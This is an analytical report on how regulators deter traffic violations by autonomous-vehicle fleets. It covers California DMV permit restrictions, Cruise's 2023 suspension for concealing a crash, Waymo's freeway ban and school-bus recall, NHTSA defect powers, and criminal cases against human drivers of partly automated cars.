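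California instead can threaten the company's permit. If each violation has a probability *q* of leading to a restriction that costs the company *L*, the condition becomes *n*(*pF* + *qL* − *b*) > *C*. Even a very small *q* can matter. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $10 per violation, nearly as much as a $115 ticket that officers write one time in ten. In practice *q* rises with repeated violations, because the DMV is much more likely to act on the fiftieth red light than on the first.

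A company reading the DMV's record in June 2026 might have put *q* close to zero, since the Assembly committee counted only two actions against permit holders in the programme's history. It would probably choose a higher figure after November's freeway ban. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV imposed the ban after earlier corrective measures had failed. A notice can raise *q* by recording a violation that the DMV might otherwise never hear about, but it adds almost nothing if the DMV rarely acts on notices or officers rarely write them.

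The sum leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which can cost far more than any ticket. It also assumes that someone at the company adds up the tickets for each address, which may not be true of a business growing by 50% a year.

### Points for a company

Fines and points both deter human drivers. Points can lead to a lost licence or a higher insurance premium, even for someone who can easily afford the fine. The SFMTA described the notice as a substitute for this whole system of penalties and points, but California has no equivalent of points for companies. The DMV can take repeated notices into account, but it has published no number of notices that would trigger a penalty. Notices may not raise a company's insurance premium either, because the rules let a company insure itself.

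Simply giving the company a licence and adding points to it would not work. Suppose a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would lose their licence after four points in a year. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year, so its fleet drove as far in an average day as that person does in five years. Under the same limit, even a fleet of excellent drivers could be off the road within days.

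Adjusting the limit for mileage solves that problem, but at four points for every 12,000 miles, Waymo could collect about 7,500 points a year before losing its permit. The human limit exists to remove the worst drivers, so a fleet that stayed just under it would drive about as badly as the worst drivers who keep their licenses. A sensible limit for a company would be closer to the rate at which ordinary drivers break the law.

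The mileage is available, because companies must report it to the DMV every quarter. The SFMTA wanted separate figures for each county and large city, but the final rule doesn't require them. A company that drove mostly on quiet suburban roads could therefore have a lower statewide violation rate than one that worked in central San Francisco, even if its software was worse. Counting violations is a bigger problem. If the count came from notices, a company's rate would depend on how many forms the local police had time to fill in, and robotaxis would appear to break fewer laws in a city where the police stopped filling them in.

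Points could instead be tied to a particular software fault. The first notice for an illegal U-turn would alert the company to the problem and give it time to release an update. A second notice for the same manoeuvre by a car running the updated software would count much more heavily, because it would suggest that the fix had failed. Like points for human drivers, this would penalize failure to learn from a ticket, and a large fleet wouldn't lose its permit just for being large. The DMV can already ask for the software version when it investigates a notice, so it could probably track repeated faults now, though an automatic penalty would need a new rule.

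## Restricting or withdrawing permission to operate

A robotaxi company can treat parking fines as an ordinary expense, but it cannot operate in California without a permit from the DMV. The DMV can withdraw that permit without identifying a driver or proving an offence in court, so in effect the company can operate only while the DMV is satisfied with it.

### What the permit covers

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules for commercial services adopted in April 2026, requires the maker of an ordinary-sized robotaxi to test it for at least 50,000 miles and describe its evidence that the car is safe. The maker must then satisfy the department that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out, so the DMV has a lot of discretion in granting and withdrawing permits.

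The permit also records where and how the cars may drive. A company that wants to add a new type of road, such as freeways, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour must apply for an amendment, pay $3,275 and wait for approval. The permit lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

To charge fares, a company needs a second permission, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services. The two agencies decide separately, so a company can win approval from one while facing enforcement action from the other.

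Until April 2026, the California DMV's only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a company's permit. The 2018 rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, usually required 30 days' written notice. It allowed immediate suspension on six grounds, including that the cars' performance showed they were not safe and that the company had "misrepresented any information related to safety". The rule did not provide for reducing a company's fleet or operating hours.

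Withdrawing a permit is a blunt measure, because it can keep a company's driverless cars off the road long after the fault is fixed. In October 2021 a driverless car that Pony.ai was testing in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A rare combination of rounding errors had made the driving system switch off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code straight away, and NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, saw no need to take the three affected cars off the road permanently. But the company did not get its permit back until late 2022, and then only for testing with a safety driver. The DMV suspended the permit again over problems with the test drivers and later restored it, but Pony.ai now operates in China.

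### Cruise

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to run a paid service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV negotiated with Cruise instead of suspending its permit, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes this cut as voluntary. It was voluntary in that the DMV could not order it, but Cruise knew the DMV could suspend its permit if it refused.

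On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet underneath it. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, which is normally sensible.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them video from the car. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. The committee's paper refers to claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found instead that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection. But it also found that the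 staff knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and didn't mention it, because they meant to rely on the video.

The DMV received the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, effective immediately and with no end date. It still allowed testing with a human at the wheel. The committee's paper calls this a revocation in one place and a suspension in another, but the difference mattered little because Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

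Other agencies then imposed penalties of their own over the following year.

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Driverless permits suspended | Unsafe cars, and misrepresenting safety information |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
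| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them. No agency fined the company for dragging a woman along the street. The criminal case was about a written report that omitted the dragging, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone at Cruise meant to hurt her, or even that the car was badly designed. Cruise admitted the offence under an agreement that let it avoid a conviction if it kept to the terms.

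The driving was one of the DMV's grounds for the suspension, and it led to a federal recall of the software. Cruise also paid the injured woman a settlement that press reports put at between $8 million and $12 million. But the settlement was compensation, and the suspension was meant to protect the public. If punishment means a penalty for a past wrong, Cruise was punished for concealment rather than for the driving.

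Cruise's robotaxi service never recovered from the suspension. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors announced before the end of 2024 that it would stop funding the service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and it now uses the technology in its driver-assistance system. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise was losing money so quickly that it might have closed even if it had shown the whole video, but it lost a year to the suspension while Waymo kept driving.

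### Why concealment needs its own penalty

A police officer who stops a human driver has usually seen the offence, but the DMV has seldom seen what an autonomous car did. The DMV relies on the company to report a crash, supply the sensor data that explains it, and later show that the new software works. A company that successfully hides a crash therefore avoids the penalty, and the fault stays in every car it runs.

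The necessary size of the penalty depends on how often concealment fails. Suppose that an honest report would cost the company *D*, perhaps in lost fares during a restriction. If the company hides the facts, the regulator finds out with probability *c* and then imposes both *D* and an extra penalty *S*. Honesty is the cheaper choice only if

*c*(*D* + *S*) > *D*, or equivalently *S* > *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

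If the regulator discovers half of what companies hide, the extra penalty for hiding it has to exceed the cost of an honest report. If it discovers only one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed nine times that cost. For a company that would lose $10 million from a restriction, that means an extra penalty of more than $90 million for hiding the reason.

In the Cruise case, *c* was high. The crash happened on a busy downtown street and firefighters had to free the victim, so somebody was bound to ask how she had ended up 20 feet from where the car first stopped. Few people would notice an empty robotaxi running a red light at three in the morning. The DMV depends most on the company's honesty for less visible violations like this one, where a fine of $2.1 million would also have the least effect.

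Losing a permit is a much larger threat than a fine of that size, but it doesn't deter a company from lying about a serious crash if an honest report would also lead to suspension. The company may as well hide the crash and hope nobody finds out. The DMV therefore needs a milder response for companies that tell it the truth. Under the 2018 rule, it could offer one only through negotiation.

Under the 2018 rule, "incorrect or misleading information" was a ground for suspension only if the company had put it in its permit application. The April 2026 version extends this to any submission, including routine data reports and answers to the DMV's questions. "Misleading" covers statements that are accurate but incomplete, such as a description of a crash that ends when the car first stops. Failing to answer a request for information is now a separate ground for suspension. The DMV can still suspend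 a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and it can now revoke the permit immediately too.

Strict rules of this kind could make companies slow and legalistic. In the first hours after a crash, engineers may not know what happened, and a company that could lose its permit over a mistaken statement will want lawyers to check everything it says. The listed grounds contain no exception for a company that makes a mistake and quickly corrects it. However, they provide that the DMV "may" act, so it can let an honest mistake pass. Published guidance on prompt corrections would be better, because a company deciding what to disclose soon after a crash can't be sure how lenient the department will be.

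### Restrictions short of a suspension

The April 2026 rules let the California DMV impose the kind of restrictions it previously had to negotiate with Cruise. The department can now reduce the number of cars in an area, restrict them to certain areas, types of road or weather, shorten their hours, or require a human on board. The list is open-ended, and the DMV announced that it could also limit speed.

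If the department decides that a company's operations pose an "imminent hazard", it can impose a restriction at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The process is quick, but the department reviews its own decision, because the hearing officer is the DMV's director or a staff member the director appoints.

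The rules' section on immediate restrictions applies to commercial permits but oddly refers to hazards from the company's "testing". A company with paying passengers might argue that the section doesn't cover its service. The argument would probably fail, because the next section lets the DMV restrict a permit immediately if "deployment" poses an imminent hazard.

To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. If the DMV is satisfied with the data, it must lift the restriction. So the DMV depends on the company's own account at this stage too.

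### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active freeway construction zones, where workers may be standing in the lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month. It issued a recall in June, after more than a dozen such entries, and resumed freeway service later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

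It is unclear how much of the May stoppage the DMV ordered. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes Groveman, the DMV's spokesman, as saying that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had followed the May incidents. Potter describes a pause by Waymo. The Assembly committee's paper, written three weeks after the incidents, listed no action against Waymo. Waymo most likely stopped by agreement, as Cruise had when it halved its fleet, although the committee may not have counted a new restriction as an action.

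The freeway incidents did not stop Waymo from expanding elsewhere. On 15 May, three days before the incidents, the company had added to its pending application for a larger paid service, and CPUC (2026) approved the application on 14 August. The approval let Waymo expand its service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start carrying passengers in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

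On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo met a traffic break on Interstate 280, a routine manoeuvre in which California Highway Patrol (CHP) cars hold back traffic, in this case so that officers could clear debris. Video taken from the front row of waiting cars shows the Waymo edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap to block it, and the Waymo eventually returned to the queue, according to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The CHP said it had not been in touch with Waymo before or after the encounter. There was no report of a citation, but the video had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November.

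The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, six days after the first incident, and the order became public on 17 November. By then the five days for requesting a hearing had probably run out. The order bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways" (Groveman, in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo's cars may still use ordinary streets.

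The DMV found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", a narrower ground than the news coverage suggested. Groveman said that the traffic break had contributed to the order, but the finding is about construction zones. The repetition probably mattered most. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, as Waymo pointed out, and a single wrong turn past some cones might have led only to a warning, but these entries came after a pause, a recall and a set of corrections that were supposed to prevent them.

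Waymo did not publicly dispute the finding. It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had been using freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's order did not apply in the last three. Waymo presumably saw little point in arguing that software too dangerous for California freeways was safe in other states, where a crash during the dispute would have been hard to explain.

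The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. As of 18 November it had given no timetable, and it does not appear to have lifted the ban by early December.

### Fast, but seldom used

The freeway order stopped a violation across the whole fleet in a week, whereas thousands of parking tickets had not stopped illegal parking in two years. It applied to every Waymo in California, so nobody had to catch each car in the act. It also works whether or not the company finds a fix, because a car that is not on the freeway can't drive into a freeway work zone. That matters because a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a problem, as Waymo, and apparently the DMV, did before the May episode.

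It is hard to get a regulator to use this power. By the committee's count, the DMV had acted against only Pony.ai and Cruise by June 2026, though it had many other occasions to act. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets. The committee counted no DMV action against Waymo's permit.

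Some of this reluctance came from the old rules, which gave the DMV nothing milder than suspension. Suspending the state's only large robotaxi service because it handled a power cut badly would have been hard to defend. The new graduated restrictions should help, and the freeway order, issued about six months after they took effect, suggests that they have. But that is only one order, and it came after a widely watched video of a robotaxi trying to get past the police. Nobody knows yet whether the DMV will restrict a permit over a routine problem that nobody has filmed.

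Restrictions also hurt people who did nothing wrong. When robotaxi freeway service opened, a passenger could ride 45 miles from near San Francisco City Hall to San José's airport, mostly on Route 101, according to Police1. If the cars were restricted to city streets, the trip would take so much longer that few people would choose it. They would mostly drive themselves or hire a human driver, which could do more harm than the inconvenience if human drivers are more dangerous than robotaxis.

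### Whether the ban makes the roads safer

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is fairly strong for injuries in general and weak for freeways. Waymo claims, from its own comparisons, that its cars' driverless miles involved 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that injured someone. These figures depend on choosing human drivers who cover similar roads, but the gap is so large that a moderately unfair comparison would not account for all of it.

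Federal crash reports provide a limited outside check. According to the committee, companies have reported 218 injury crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, of which seven caused serious injuries and two caused deaths. Those numbers are small, but they aren't rates because they don't account for miles driven. Deaths are also too rare to be much evidence of how safe the vehicles are. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have been involved in less than one death over the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in California, so a fleet could have driven that far without a death and still have been no safer than they are.

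None of these figures separates freeways from city streets. Waymo's public freeway service ran for about six months before the May pause and for only part of the autumn after it, so most of the miles behind the 95% figure must come from slower roads. People also crash less often per mile on freeways, which leaves less room for a robotaxi to improve on them. The entries into construction zones injured nobody, so they would not appear in an injury statistic, and a fleet with an excellent injury record could still be at risk of hitting a road crew.

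To judge whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes, the DMV would need to compare the serious crashes it prevents in construction zones with those it adds by moving passengers to human drivers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human drivers have one serious crash for every 10 million freeway miles and that Waymo really does avoid 95% of them. Every 10 million miles that passengers switch to human drivers then adds 0.95 serious crashes, so construction-zone mistakes would have to cause more than that over the same distance for the ban to reduce harm. More than a dozen entries into construction zones had led to no injuries by June, which suggests that the risk from each is modest. But the total risk depends on how many freeway miles the cars had driven and how many workers they came near, and neither figure appears to be public.

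Who bears the risk matters as well as the average. Passengers get most of the benefit of a freeway robotaxi, but road workers bear a disproportionate share of this particular risk and have no say in whether the car enters a coned-off work zone. A regulator could reasonably refuse to trade one group's safety for another's when the fault is known and the company may be able to fix it. That argument is much weaker for a full suspension, which would also have taken Waymo's cars off the city streets, where the evidence for them is best.

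Limiting the order to freeways therefore avoided most of the possible harm to safety. The rules also allowed the milder option of letting the cars stay on freeways with a human at the wheel. Waymo has ended up close to that. Its passengers can't use the freeways, but the company is still testing there with trained specialists in the driver's seat, who can brake for the cones if the software doesn't.

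## Treating a broken traffic rule as a defect in the whole fleet

California's freeway order applies only within the state. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, can act against a fleet anywhere in the country, but it regulates vehicles and does not write traffic tickets. To act on a broken traffic rule, it has to treat the violation as a defect in the product.

A Waymo that drives past a stopped school bus is running the same software as thousands of other Waymos, and most of them would probably do the same in that situation. A human driver's offence reveals almost nothing about how other people drive, so it would make little sense to treat it as a wider defect. A police officer only has to establish what one car did, whereas NHTSA has to work out how often the software will do it again.

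### From complaint to recall

NHTSA defines a safety defect as a fault in a vehicle's design, construction or performance that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes. The agency learns of possible defects from complaints, crash reports and the news. If one looks serious, investigators open a preliminary evaluation and demand data from the manufacturer, and they may follow it with a longer engineering analysis. NHTSA can then order a recall, but manufacturers usually announce one first. In a typical case described by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023 because its cars braked too hard and other drivers ran into them, and closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall.

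A company recalling its software has to tell NHTSA which vehicles run it, what is wrong, and how the company will fix it free of charge. Sometimes a company files before it has a fix, as Waymo did in May 2026 when it reported that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had already tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe the remedy in an amended report. If the problem continues after a recall, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to investigate whether the fix was adequate.

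### Waymo and stopped school buses

Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video in September 2025 of a Waymo driving around a school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped for the bus, which had its red lights flashing. It then turned across the front of the bus and drove away down the other side, passing both of the bus's extended warning arms and coming near children who were getting off.

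NHTSA had only this one incident on file when it opened its evaluation on 17 October. But Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought the cars had very likely done the same thing before.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, lawyers for the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

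By then Waymo had found a cause, which it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, it could classify a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

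Engineers identified this in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed a report covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the new software. Waymo owned them all, so it had no customers to notify.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo assured the Austin school district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, but five of the district's 19 violations came after that letter. Some cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so these five violations don't prove that it failed. Later violations are harder to explain by the delay. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past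 school buses*. A school official lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, and afterwards the cars "had another two or three violations", he said in an article reproduced by the Oregon Legislature.

The best-documented case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

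The November update alone could not have prevented this. It dealt with cars that wrongly decided to get out of a bus's way, but this car had stopped correctly and asked for help. NHTSA had apparently allowed for such a cause in December, when its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded Waymo's data and defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". That seems broad enough to cover an assistant in Michigan. In March, Senator Markey urged the agency to investigate remote assistance across the industry (Markey (2026)).

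The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot order a recall, was still investigating the school-bus incidents in November 2026. That month NHTSA closed its own evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix was supposedly complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

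Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software update, but incidents could still have become much rarer, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update and the period after it lasted nearly a year. The totals would show whether they did, but NHTSA marked them confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires someone to notice the violation.

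### Emergency crews and the San Francisco blackout

A fleet can also cause serious trouble even when no single car does anything an officer would ticket. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they handled 7,000 of them, but a car occasionally sends a request for a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025)). So many cars sent requests at once that they overwhelmed Waymo's staff, Smart Cities Dive reported.

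The result was 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's Bay Area fleet was probably smaller than that, so some cars must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

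It is sensible for one car to pause at a dark junction to check. The fault was in a design that let hundreds of cars depend on the same few people at once, which cannot be recorded on a traffic ticket. According to the Assembly committee, California's DMV had been learning of stranded robotaxis from the news and social media. Companies must now report them, including whether several cars stopped at the same time.

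In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the job, so a company can't defend itself by saying that nothing malfunctioned.

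The letter was a warning rather than an order. As the lawyer Kara Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, it set no performance standard and named no company. NHTSA required developers only to bring their solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of the month, and threatened enforcement against those that did not act. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The second problem is the kind of failure NHTSA was complaining about, but it is unclear whether the July letter had anything to do with it.

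### How many violations make a defect

American courts have never required a part to fail every time to count as defective. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures". Whether the number is significant depends partly on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety.

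One way to judge Waymo's record is to compare it with that of human drivers. Its cars had 25 recorded violations for illegally passing stopped school buses in roughly 13 weeks, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one every million miles. School transport officials have used bus drivers' one-day counts to estimate that Americans illegally pass stopped buses around 40 million times a year, or about once every 80,000 miles they drive. On these figures, Waymo's cars did it about a twelfth as often per mile.

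The comparison makes Waymo look better than it should, because the human estimate includes whatever bus drivers saw, while the Waymo count includes only what two school districts caught. A fairer measure would be violations per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each of its cars had encountered, but the answer does not appear to be public. Still, human drivers are clearly bad at stopping for school buses. Six vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January, and the NTSB describes the other five as ordinary passenger vehicles.

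Even if Waymo's cars are much better than people at stopping for buses, the August software was probably defective. The closest comparable part is the previous software version, which according to Waymo did not have this fault. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses and decided on a recall anyway. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but said the company had to recognise "when our behavior should be better" (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

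That standard is reasonable for a software correction, which can fix the fault while the cars stay on the road, but it would be a poor one for grounding the fleet, since human drivers may illegally pass more buses. The more a remedy disrupts a service that is safer overall, the stronger the evidence of danger should be.

A manufacturer can't defend a risky design by pointing out that people drive the same way. NHTSA obtained a recall of a Tesla feature that rolled through stop signs, even though many human drivers do this. But not every broken rule is a safety defect. A Waymo that carefully crosses a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck breaks the law but doesn't necessarily create an unreasonable risk. The cars that froze in the blackout did create a risk, mostly by being cautious.

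### Whether a recall punishes anyone

A recall carries no fine, but it can still be expensive for an ordinary carmaker, which has to write to owners, supply parts and pay dealers to fit them. Waymo's school-bus recall involved none of that, and the company had finished the repair 23 days before it filed the report. Waymo probably spent little on the filing beyond the staff time to write it, though it did get some bad publicity.

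Recalls cost a company more when it limits its service while it looks for a fix, as NHTSA says Waymo did with freeway driving in the construction-zone recall. In the school-bus case, Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a comparable limit, a pause of just over eight hours a day that included both rush hours. NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had paused or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the pause, according to the district's police, who had cited the company 20 times (Fox Business). NHTSA does not appear to have insisted on it.

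The largest penalty the agency threatens in these documents is for withholding information. If Waymo had failed to answer the December request, it could have owed up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. Austin's tickets were $300 each, so 20 of them would come to $6,000. The difference makes some sense, because NHTSA can't identify a fault in the software without the company's data. But a company that answers honestly and fixes its software pays almost nothing for the violations themselves.

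The recall adds a public record and a duty that continues after the first repair. A traffic court has no reason to check whether the car still breaks the rule once the fine is paid. Waymo had to explain in writing what its software did and when the company knew. When violations continued, NHTSA could hold Waymo to its claim that it had fixed the fault, and the agency's query may lead to a new or wider recall.

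### Federal and state powers

Because states police driving and NHTSA regulates vehicles, both can act on the same incident. The Austin school district's police cited Waymo under Texas law for passing buses while NHTSA investigated the software. When Waymos drove into construction zones, California restricted the company's permit, and the recall covered the software everywhere. Cities have the least power. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that local emergency crews in California and Texas can generally only ask a company to change how it operates, because the states regulate driverless cars.

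Federal law bars a state from setting its own vehicle safety standard only where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance. No federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system should behave around a school bus or a fire engine. NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has started work on performance standards and on its first major guidance for developers since 2017. Once a standard is in force, a company could argue that a state may not demand anything different. Ordinary traffic laws would probably survive, since they apply to whoever is driving rather than to how a company builds the car, but a state permit condition about the same behaviour might not.

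Congress could override state rules sooner. In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked it to create a voluntary pilot programme with "preemptive authority", which would let federal rules override state law for the companies that joined. He wanted the programme included in the bill to renew federal transport funding, which was due to expire on 30 September. A House committee had already advanced its version of the bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which included a framework for autonomous commercial vehicles.

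A separate bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would turn NHTSA's July letter into enforceable duties. Companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds; San Francisco's dispatchers once waited 53 minutes during the blackout. Companies would also have two minutes to obey an official notice to keep their cars out of an area, and could face civil penalties if they didn't. None of the proposals had become law as of 31 July 2026, when Fischer reviewed them.

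## When a person supervises the car or asks it to break a rule

Nobody sat at the wheel of the Waymos that passed school buses, so the authorities had to deal with the company. Many more cars can steer, brake and change lanes by themselves but need a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. When one of these cars breaks the law, police can ticket that person and prosecutors can bring charges. The person may have failed to stop the software's mistake or picked a setting that let the car break the rule.

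### Three fatal crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as its safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the street. According to Fortune (2019), federal investigators found that the car's automated braking was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", so it was up to Vasquez to intervene.

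The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county's prosecutor to decide whether to bring charges. That prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter, but she recommended that an expert analyse the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night", and she sent the case back to the first county.

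Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which KTNV says carries at least a year in prison. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

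The defendant in the Los Angeles case was an ordinary customer, a limousine driver named Kevin Aziz Riad. On 29 December 2019 he was at the wheel of a Tesla using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when it left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light in Gardena and hit another car, killing two people. He was apparently the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partly automated car (Krisher and Dazio (2022)). A Tesla engineer testified that no brakes were applied (The Truth About Cars, *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*).

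Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but got two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, community service and a "hospital and morgue program", according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. In December 2023, while the court was deciding how much restitution Riad owed, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix the system meant to ensure that Autopilot users pay attention (Fortune (2023)). The recall doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the Gardena crash, but its timing makes it odd that only Riad had to answer for inattention.

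The third crash led to a civil trial, where a jury could consider the conduct of both the driver and the company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, according to CBT News, and Tesla was the only defendant in court.

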